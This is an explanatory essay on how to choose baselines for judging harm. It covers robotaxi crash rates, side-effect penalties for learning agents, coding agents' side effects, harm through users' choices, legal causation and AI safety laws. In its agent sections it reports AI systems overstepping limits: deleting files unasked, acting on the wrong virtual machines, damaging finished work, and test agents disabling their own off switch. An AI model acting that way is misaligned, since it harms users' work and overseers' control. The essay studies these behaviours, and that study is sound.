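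Injuries fell partly because driverless cars are often empty. Nearly half of the cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all US driverless operators with those of human drivers and found that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. But this can't explain most of Waymo's overall reduction, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82%.

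Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. This may be why rear-end crashes have fallen least, since better driving does less to prevent being hit from behind.

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it represents how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have avoided harming the girl in Santa Monica.

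### Fewer injuries, different victims

A lower injury rate doesn't mean that the people still injured would have been injured anyway. Imagine a city of 100,000 people where human drivers would injure 1,000 people in a year and driverless cars would injure 180, which is 82% fewer. If the two sets of injuries are independent, the numbers are roughly:

| | Injured with human drivers | Safe with human drivers |
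|---|---|---|
| Injured with driverless cars | 2 | 178 |
| Safe with driverless cars | 998 | 98,822 |

So the change spares 998 people and injures 178 who would have been safe. Some people are in more danger than others whoever is driving, so the true overlap would be larger than two. It would probably still be small, because a crash depends on who is where at a particular second, and replacing the cars changes that.

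But this also makes counting the newly injured a poor way to judge a fleet. Driverless cars as dangerous as human drivers would injure 1,000 people, of whom 990 would otherwise have been safe. Cars that halved injuries would spare 995 people and injure 495 others. Someone using Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility with a weight λ of 2 would reject those cars, because the overall reduction of 500 injuries is less than twice the 495 new injuries.

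Koopman thinks the public will judge whether self-driving cars are "better than a human driver" one crash at a time. If that means asking whether each victim would have been safe in ordinary traffic, even an excellent fleet will fail the test in almost every crash. A victim has a stronger complaint if a little more caution or an affordable change in design would have prevented that particular crash, and this complaint doesn't depend on how an average human would have driven.

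## A vase on a conveyor belt: baselines for an agent that acts over time

Waymo and Koopman disagreed partly about when the imaginary human driver should take over from the taxi. The same question arises for any agent that takes a sequence of actions, because defining its baseline requires choosing when the alternative history splits from the actual one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this question for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. If the reward covers only the task, an agent that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Designers can't list every such accident in advance, so Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

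*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent will walk around the vase but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

This penalty applies to changes in the world whether or not they affect anyone's well-being, so it is only a rough substitute for a measure of harm. But it also needs a baseline, and the effects of a bad one are easy to see in the agent's behavior.

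### Interference, offsetting and delayed effects

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at the last step, having acted as it really did until then.

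Doing nothing here has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

They test these baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone. In another, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

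The starting state works well as a baseline for the vase, which was intact at the start. But the sushi was uneaten at the start, and eating it can't be undone. The agent would be penalized once the customer ate, so it takes the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The past baseline failed in the same way when it counted a decline caused by disease as harm done by the doctor.

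With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to take the dish, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the vase would have broken, so once the agent rescues it, the world contains an intact vase that the baseline lacks, and the agent can be penalized for that difference at every step. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, an action called *offsetting*.

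Stepwise inaction avoids both problems. The customer would still eat if the agent did nothing at the last step, and a vase that is already off the belt would stay off. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, at the step when it also earns the reward.

But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* a belt. The vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the last step, so the agent is never penalized. To correct this, Krakovna and colleagues use *inaction rollouts*. They predict what would happen from both the current state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and compare the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

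### Counting the states that are out of reach

The penalty also needs a measure of distance. One option is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But the first irreversible change already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability* instead:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(0, *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*)),

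where the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it is 0.99 to the power of the number of steps needed.

A toy model with three states covers both the vase and the sushi. The object is on the belt, off the belt, or gone (broken or eaten). The agent can bring about any of the three states from either of the first two, but it cannot bring the object back once it is gone.

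| From | On the belt | Off the belt | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off the belt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the sushi example, the starting-state baseline is "on the belt". If the customer eats the sushi, two of the three states are out of reach, so *d* = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, all three states are still reachable and *d* = 0, so this baseline gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

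For the rescued vase, the inaction baseline is "gone". The agent can reach every state that it could reach from there, and two more, so *d* = 0 and there is nothing to offset. With discounting, if it takes two steps to put the vase back and let it break, *R* for "gone" is 0.99² = 0.9801 instead of 1, and *d* is 0.0199/3, or about 0.007. This penalty is tiny, but it applies at every step, and the agent can end it by letting the vase break. If the formula counts gains as well as losses, *d* is about 2/3 and the incentive to let the vase break is much stronger.

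Relative reachability penalises greater damage more, but not in proportion to the damage. If each vase in a room can be intact or broken, breaking one puts half of the combinations out of reach, so *d* = 1/2. Breaking a hundred gives *d* = 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. The measure would then depend on human values, which it was meant to avoid specifying.

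### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in these two worlds and in a third, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. A score of 1 means the intended behaviour and 0 means the bad one. With relative reachability as the measure, the results were:

| | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
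| Starting state | 0 | Good | Good |
| Inaction | Good | 0 with discounting | Good |
| Stepwise inaction | Good | Good | Good |

Without discounting, the inaction baseline also did well on the vase task, as long as only losses counted. The cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can still reach the baseline state, failed in the box world with every baseline.

Agents without any penalty already behaved well in the sushi and vase worlds, so those two worlds mainly show that a bad baseline can make an agent worse. Only the box world shows a penalty preventing damage, and all three baselines worked there. The researchers also chose the weight β that led to the best behaviour, as measured by a score that the agent never saw. Designers would rarely have such a score outside a simulation.

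They also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. A designer can record the starting state, but both inaction baselines require causal predictions, and the penalty is only as good as those predictions.

### Doing nothing in a moving car

Even if an agent can predict perfectly what would happen if it did nothing, that outcome is a poor baseline when it would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would crash the car. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee all over the seats, because a crash would be worse. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but say that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

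*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives another driving example. An agent speeds up on a straight road, and the car will keep moving unless the agent brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Inaction rollouts penalize the agent for the predicted collision when it speeds up, but the penalty is the same whether or not it later stops. When the agent reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably get one for braking.

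The ordinary inaction baseline gets this right, because the pedestrian would be safe if the car had never set off. Braking offsets the effect of speeding up, just as closing the front door when you go to the store offsets the effect of opening it. Offsetting is bad in the vase case only because it undoes what the agent was supposed to achieve, and an agent can't recognise that without knowing what the task is for.

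Vika therefore suggests keeping the inaction baseline and changing the reward. If the agent earns a point for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for moving it, the agent loses more reward by breaking the vase than it avoids in penalties, unless the penalty is very heavy. This seems a good solution where designers can write such a reward, but they then have to put their knowledge of the task into the reward instead of the baseline.

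A commenter asked whether the baseline should describe what ought to happen. Krakovna replied that it should describe what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. She added that specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each environment. But in the red-light example, the agent itself causes what happens by default. Richens and colleagues accept the need for human input when they make standard clinical policy the default action for a doctor.

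### Later penalties

The inaction baseline predates these experiments. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed it in 2017, and Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli later introduced the stepwise version. Turner and his colleagues also developed *attainable utility preservation*, which replaces the list of states with a set of arbitrary goals. This method penalizes the agent for any change in how well it could achieve each goal, including improvements.

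Penalizing an agent for improvements as well as losses can matter for safety. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. But agents penalized for any change are also penalized for changes people want.

Krakovna later worked on penalties based on *future tasks*, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). The agent earns a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, compared with a baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes this as a variant of relative reachability and says the two are equivalent when the environment involves no chance.

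### Side effects of language model agents

Today's agents edit software, send emails and manage calendars, often while people are working in the same files. Researchers can't feasibly compute reachability between all possible states of a company's files, but they still need a baseline to decide what counts as a side effect.

Interference has occurred in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. This in effect drops the starting state as a baseline, since the user's edits no longer count as changes to undo.

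OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training agents to undo their own changes after a long task while keeping the user's. The goal is to restore the inaction baseline, the files as they would be if only the user had worked on them. On difficult cases, the score for undoing the agent's work perfectly rose from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 to 0.52 for GPT-5.5. The score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

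The starting state is still a reasonable baseline when nobody else is editing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the final files with the original ones and allows for changes the task required. In its file-management tasks, an agent built with the smolagents framework and GPT-5 deleted files without being asked in 24% of cases. Restoring a saved copy, as *Planarian* (2026) proposes, can reverse some of this damage, but it can't make a leaked password secret again, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out.

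*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that resembles stepwise inaction with rollouts. An agent has correct, finished work in front of it when someone falsely blames that work for a later problem. Doing nothing would cause no harm. The researchers run a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect securely to a website, on whatever state the agent leaves, and measure harm as the share that fail. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs, undoing something it should have left alone, as the agent did when it returned the vase to the belt.

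Other researchers compare what the agent did with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as any change outside an explicit list of permitted ones, apart from routine bookkeeping. For example, cancelling a whole series of meetings counts if the user asked to cancel only one. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. Without those tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1%.

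This baseline avoids the problem of the moving car because the request supplies knowledge of the task. But it measures obedience more directly than harm. For example, it counts a harmless extra comment on a support ticket but not an authorised email that ruins someone's reputation.

It also requires agents to work out permissions that users rarely spell out. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of the runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes similar behaviour partly to a model treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others and may have lost unsaved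 work.

Newer models do better on at least some tests. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. This condition is close to Koopman's standard for robotaxis, and it would excuse breaking eggs to make an omelette but not breaking the vase.

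All these comparisons depend on noticing what changed, which AI judges often fail to do. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best judge correctly labelled 24.1% of bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes, though it may have noticed some of the remaining side effects and put them in the wrong category. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), a judge that read only the record of an agent's actions caught 53% of confirmed harms in two test environments. Adding the findings of a second judge, which inspected the state the agent left behind, raised this to 94%.

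## A model whose user does the damage: harm through other people's choices

An agent that deletes someone's files does the damage itself, but a language model's answer usually does no damage until a person acts on it. Suppose a man asks a model how to make a poison, the model tells him, and he poisons visitors to a fair. He has clearly harmed them, but whether the answer harmed them too depends on what he would have done if the model had refused, and on whether his own decision counts among the answer's effects.

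### One other source, and then ten

Let *M* be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it refuses. In the same way, *S* records whether the man looks for the recipe elsewhere, *K* whether he ends up with it, and *D* whether he poisons people. He is determined, and a website has the same recipe, but he will go there only if the model refuses. The equations are:

- *S* = ¬*M*.
- *K* = *M* ∨ *S*.
- *D* = *K*.

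The answer did no harm under a but-for test, because without it the man would have gone to the website and poisoned the same people. This is another case of preemption, with the website as the backup cause, like the cannonball in the earlier example.

The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the opposite result. Because the man did not visit the website, AC2 permits holding *S* at 0, and with *S* held there, he would have no recipe without the answer. If the default is that the visitors are well, the answer harmed them. It also did strict harm, because a refusal would have turned out just as badly for them and the definition of strict harm allows ties.

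Adding nine more websites changes neither verdict as long as the man is sure to find one of them, but real people often fail to find sources. Suppose he has a 20% chance of finding each of the other sources, independently. With one other source, a refusal would have prevented the attack with probability 0.8. With ten, the probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The harm that the formula of Richens and colleagues assigns to the answer falls in the same proportion, although the model gave the same answer and the victims have the same injuries.

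On the actual-cause definition, it makes no difference how many other sources the man could have used, since he used none of them. That seems right about the model. But if he mixed the poison in a saucepan, the shop that sold him the saucepan is also an actual cause of the poisoning, even if the shop next door sold saucepans too. A useful definition should distinguish the model's role from the shop's.

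### Leaving out a route

Richens and colleagues offer a second tool, *path-specific harm*, which counts harm only along chosen causal routes. It takes four steps to calculate.

1. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it, and choose which arrows to keep.
2. Infer the noise from what happened, as in the calculation about Maria's illness.
3. Rewrite the equations so that an input arriving along an excluded arrow stays at its actual value, while the other inputs are free to change.
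4. Set the action to the default, recompute the outcome, and count any loss of utility.

Suppose a variable has the equation *V* = *f*(*p*, *q*, *e*), where *p* stands for the inputs along kept arrows, *q* for those along excluded arrows and *e* for the noise. The new equation is *V* = *f*(*p*\*, *q*, *e*), where *p*\* is the value *p* would have under the default action and *q* keeps its actual value. The harm formula for the two treatments then applies unchanged to the rewritten model.

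Excluding an arrow is more selective than holding a variable fixed. It blocks only the influence of one variable on one other, whereas holding a variable fixed stops anything from changing it and makes it pass the same value to everything downstream.

For the poisoner, there are at least three ways to compare the answer with a refusal:

| | *M* | *S* | *K* | *D* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
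| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Refusal, all routes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal, excluding *M* → *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal, excluding *K* → *D* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row leaves out the fact that the man would have gone to the website after a refusal, so the answer counts as causing all of the harm. The last row leaves out the recipe's effect on his decision to attack, so the harm is zero, and it would be zero even if no other source had the recipe.

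### The thief and the shooter

Richens and colleagues use two stories to defend the freedom to choose routes, in response to what Carlson, Johansson and Risberg call the problem of preventing worse.

In the first example, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him through a market. Eve, the better thief, is going to take both dollars. Alice notices Eve and takes one dollar first. Eve can't rob someone who has just been robbed, so she gives up.

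In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her and can't get a clear shot at her, but she can shoot Bob. She does, and he dies without pain.

Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not, but the same causal model fits both stories. Let *E* be 1 if Eve is there, *A* be 1 if Alice acts, and *W* be 1 if Eve carries out her plan; each is 0 otherwise. Bob's outcome *Y* is 2 if neither Alice nor Eve acts, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does. If we leave out a variable that only records that Alice succeeds, the equations are *A* = *E*, *W* = *E* ∧ ¬*A*, and *Y* = *A* + 2(1 − *A*)(1 − *W*).

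| | *E* | *A* | *W* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice does nothing, all routes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice does nothing, excluding *A* → *W* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If you count every route by which Alice affected Bob, she left him one unit better off, so the *total* harm is zero. If you exclude her effect on Eve, she left him one unit worse off, and Richens and colleagues call this loss the *direct* harm. They use the direct harm for the thief and the total harm for the shooter, reasoning that Alice fired precisely because of what the shot would do to Eve's plan, so leaving that effect out would be perverse.

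They add that one can also calculate the direct harm of the shot, which is one unit, to judge whether shooting people is harmful in itself. They consider the question "did Alice harm Bob?" ambiguous in both stories, and say that context changes how people interpret it.

### Who picks the route

Beckers and colleagues objected that a modeller can tailor the verdict by choosing the routes, and asked for a principled way to choose them. The cases of the thief and the shooter strengthen this objection because their equations and utilities are the same, so the model provides no basis for deciding which row to use.

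Richens and colleagues reply that researchers routinely choose which causal routes to count. They imagine a trial in which patients who don't get the drug receive extra care instead. The extra care makes the drug's total benefit misleadingly small, so a researcher who wants to know what the drug does will exclude that route. The definition of a treatment effect leaves this choice to the researcher, and no one thinks it is defective for that reason.

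That is a fair point, but the researcher knows which question she is asking before she has the results. In the two stories about Alice, the main evidence for choosing a route is that it gives the verdict people already accept. A rule for choosing would have to work for new cases, and two candidates come to mind.

What they say about the shooter suggests one rule, which is to include an effect on other people if the agent acted in order to bring it about. This handles both stories. But suppose the shooter is a bounty hunter who knows nothing about the torture and only wants Bob dead. The rule then excludes her effect on Eve and implies that she harms Bob, though the same bullet spares him the same agony. People might agree that she harms him, but they may then be judging Alice rather than what happened to Bob. Hanna's account of Bobby Knight had a similar problem because it made harm depend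 on the attacker's intentions. The rule also excuses careless people. A company that releases a model for profit doesn't intend anyone to be poisoned, so the poisoning would never count.

The other candidate is to exclude every causal path that runs through another person's decision. Richens and colleagues suggest this for measuring an action's direct harm, and it works well for the earlier case in which Alice stole $*K* from Bob and Eve gave him the same amount. The total harm there is zero. But if you exclude the theft's effect on Eve, the comparison includes her gift even without the theft. Bob would then have been $*K* richer, so the direct harm is $*K*. This lets us punish Alice in proportion to the theft and credit Eve for making up Bob's loss.

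The rule makes the comparison with a strange world in which Eve hands over $*K* for no reason, but it gives a sensible result. It fails for the poisoner, because the only route from the model's answer to the victims runs through his decision. If the rule excludes that route, no answer can count as harming anyone by way of a user.

Under the same rule, then, the thief counts as having done harm but the model does not. Reporting both the direct and the total harm would at least stop a modeller from hiding the less convenient one. Someone would still have to decide which matters for blame, for compensation or for whether to release a model.

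### Intervening acts in law

Courts have long faced this problem. Judges usually ask first whether the defendant's conduct was a cause of the injury, often using a but-for test. They then ask whether an *intervening act*, something that happened between the conduct and the injury, relieves the defendant of responsibility.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic account, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act, meant to produce the harm, normally breaks the causal chain. A reflex doesn't break it, and neither does the act of someone who doesn't know what he is doing. The poisoner knew what he was doing, so on this account he caused the injuries and the model only gave him the means.

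But Hart and Honoré recognised that people sometimes have a duty to guard against such an act. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery from the house. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the court made the decorator pay, because locking the door was supposed to keep thieves out.

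American courts put more weight on *foreseeability*. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* is an earlier version of the summary of US law that supplies the test for defective designs. Under it, a third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving was the obvious danger of such a contest.

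In the causal model, this rule keeps the arrow from the recipe to the attack if the risk of such an attack was a reason for the developer to be careful. That distinguishes the developer's model from the saucepan, because a shop has no special reason to expect poisoners among its customers. The rule also has the advantage that one can apply it before knowing how a particular case turned out.

Under this rule, you need to know what care the developer owed before you can say whether its model did harm. This raises the same worry about circularity as the golf clubs example, but the worry is milder here because the duty can rest on the danger to the public, without first deciding who harmed whom. A more serious limitation is that the rule covers only one of the two arrows, and a court can't use it to decide how to treat the website.

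Legislators have drawn on these ideas for AI. Under an early text from the New York State Senate, harm by "an intervening human actor" would count against a developer only under certain conditions. One condition, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, was that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeals that text and provides only that a large developer may still argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible.

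According to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, California's Civil Code now bars defendants from using one version of that argument, the claim that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the developer in the poisoning case could argue that the poisoner was at fault.

### What California counts as a contribution

California's legislature has twice passed bills about the worst harms from AI models, and each had to choose a baseline. The first, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The second, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s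 SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a weaker sequel.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines critical harms as certain disasters that a model "caused or materially enabled". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use or release, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

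SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", but the phrase doesn't require a but-for cause, since one can contribute materially to something that would have happened anyway. The poisoner's website can still matter because both bills exclude some information that people could have found elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a "covered model", roughly one that cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", a term that covers models of any size.

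The difference matters more than it may seem. On a plain reading, the two exclusions would apply to information from a large new model as follows:

| Where else the information is | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A popular website | Excluded | Excluded |
| One obscure specialist paper | Perhaps not excluded | Probably excluded |
| Fragments in many papers, which the model puts together | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
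| A small open model that anyone can use | Excluded | Not excluded |
| A rival's largest model | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Both bills exempt information that a user could have found without the model, even if that particular user would never have looked for it. A but-for test would depend on whether he would have found it. SB 53, however, counts only sources such as libraries and websites, not other foundation models, so a developer can't defend an answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

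SB 53 also counts harm only if it comes about in certain ways. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, although a person then has to build or release the weapon. Cyberattacks and crimes such as murder and theft count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, or if it has escaped its developer's or user's control. A hacker who directs a model through an attack therefore seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047, by contrast, covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Hart and Honoré's rule would explain leaving out the hacker's attack, because the hacker acts freely and deliberately, but it would also leave out an attack by someone who used a model's help to make a chemical weapon.

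The New York State Senate copied SB 53's definition and exclusion into the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. California's wording may still change, since OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, as Chen (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

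### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the baseline behind these exclusions to open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that people should judge a model by its *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older technology such as web search already make possible. Its framework starts by identifying a specific threat, how serious that threat is without open models, and what defences exist. It then considers the evidence of added risk, how easily people could defend against it, and what the analysis assumes. The paper concluded that existing research was not good enough to say how large the marginal risk was.

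Marginal risk is a but-for comparison for a whole population. It corresponds to interventionist harm, so a randomised trial can measure it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Over several weeks in 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

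Too few people in either group completed the sequence for the trial to show much about the difference between them. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. A six-point advantage would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. Models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025, so the result is better evidence about the models of that time than about current ones.

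The measured effect of the new models also depends on what the control group used. It would probably have been smaller if the group had used the previous year's models, and larger if it had used only a library. This matters when companies release one model after another. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the last. After ten models the chance has risen by 20 points, yet every developer can correctly say that its own model added only two.

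### "Someone else would release it anyway"

Bernard Williams described the argument in 1973 in a story about George, a chemist who needs a job. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him one. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. By a but-for test, George harms nobody by accepting, and probably does some good. Williams thought this reasoning left out the important fact that George himself would be doing the work.

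A company with a dangerous model can similarly argue that holding it back will protect nobody if a rival is going to release an equally dangerous one. But if the rival is six months behind, releasing now adds six months of misuse. The company's release also affects the rival's decision, because one release makes the next easier to justify to a board or a regulator. In a causal model, this effect is an arrow from the first release to the second. A comparison that treats the second release as inevitable omits this arrow.

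The argument has a deeper problem even where the premise is true. Suppose eleven companies each offer a model with a 20% chance of giving the poisoner his recipe, independently of the others. The probability that he gets it from at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. If any one company withdrew its model, the probability would fall only to 89%. So each company adds about two points, and the eleven contributions total about 24. The other 67 points are not attributed to any company. If every model were certain to give him the recipe, the probability would stay at 100% when any one company withdrew, so each company's contribution would be zero.

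As with the people who shot Z, one can say that the companies together harmed the victims although none did so alone. That may be true, but it gives no company a reason to stop, because each takes the others' conduct as given, including decisions they made for the same reason. Suppose there are only two companies, and neither would have released its model if the other had held back. Both count as causing the harm under a but-for test that includes this influence, since either company could have prevented both releases by holding back. If the test instead treats the other company's release as settled, neither company counts as causing the harm.

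Some companies have written a version of the argument into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a similar provision, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Version 3, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

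OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's prevents the worst outcome, in which two companies with the same rule take turns undercutting each other. But it still lets the least careful developer set everyone else's baseline. The judgement about overall risk is also a but-for test, which becomes easier to pass as more companies release dangerous models.

SB 53 rules out part of this reasoning, since another company's foundation model never counts as the alternative source. But the act lets each developer set its level of safeguards in its own published framework. If a company's framework allows it to relax those safeguards after a rival's release, it could do so and still comply with the act, even if the result met the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

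## A doctor choosing among three drugs: harm judged by facts or by evidence

Whether a developer should have guarded against a poisoner depends on what it could have foreseen, but the injuries he causes are the same whether or not anyone foresaw them. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a choice in which the evidence and the facts support different answers.

Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug would certainly cure him partially. Either the red drug or the blue drug would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. If she gives him nothing, he will have the complaint for life. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman assigned a value of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, 0 to the permanent complaint and −100 to death.

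| | If red is the cure | If blue is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Red drug | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Blue drug | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safe drug comes second in both columns, so Jill knows that it is not the best drug for John. Each of the risky drugs has an even chance of being the best. She should still give him the safe one, because it has by far the highest expected value. A risky drug would have a higher expected value only if she were more than 93% sure that it was the cure.

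The same thing happens with harm. Suppose the red drug is in fact the cure, and the default utility in Beckers and colleagues' definition is the value of a complete cure. The safe drug then harms John by 10, and the red drug does no harm. A doctor determined to do no actual harm would have to gamble. If she minimises *expected* harm instead, she chooses the safe drug, which has an expected harm of 10, compared with 50 for no drug and 75 for either of the other two drugs.

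### Facts, beliefs and evidence

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, Derek Parfit thought that people use "wrong" in several senses and disagree needlessly when they confuse them. Three of his senses are:

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
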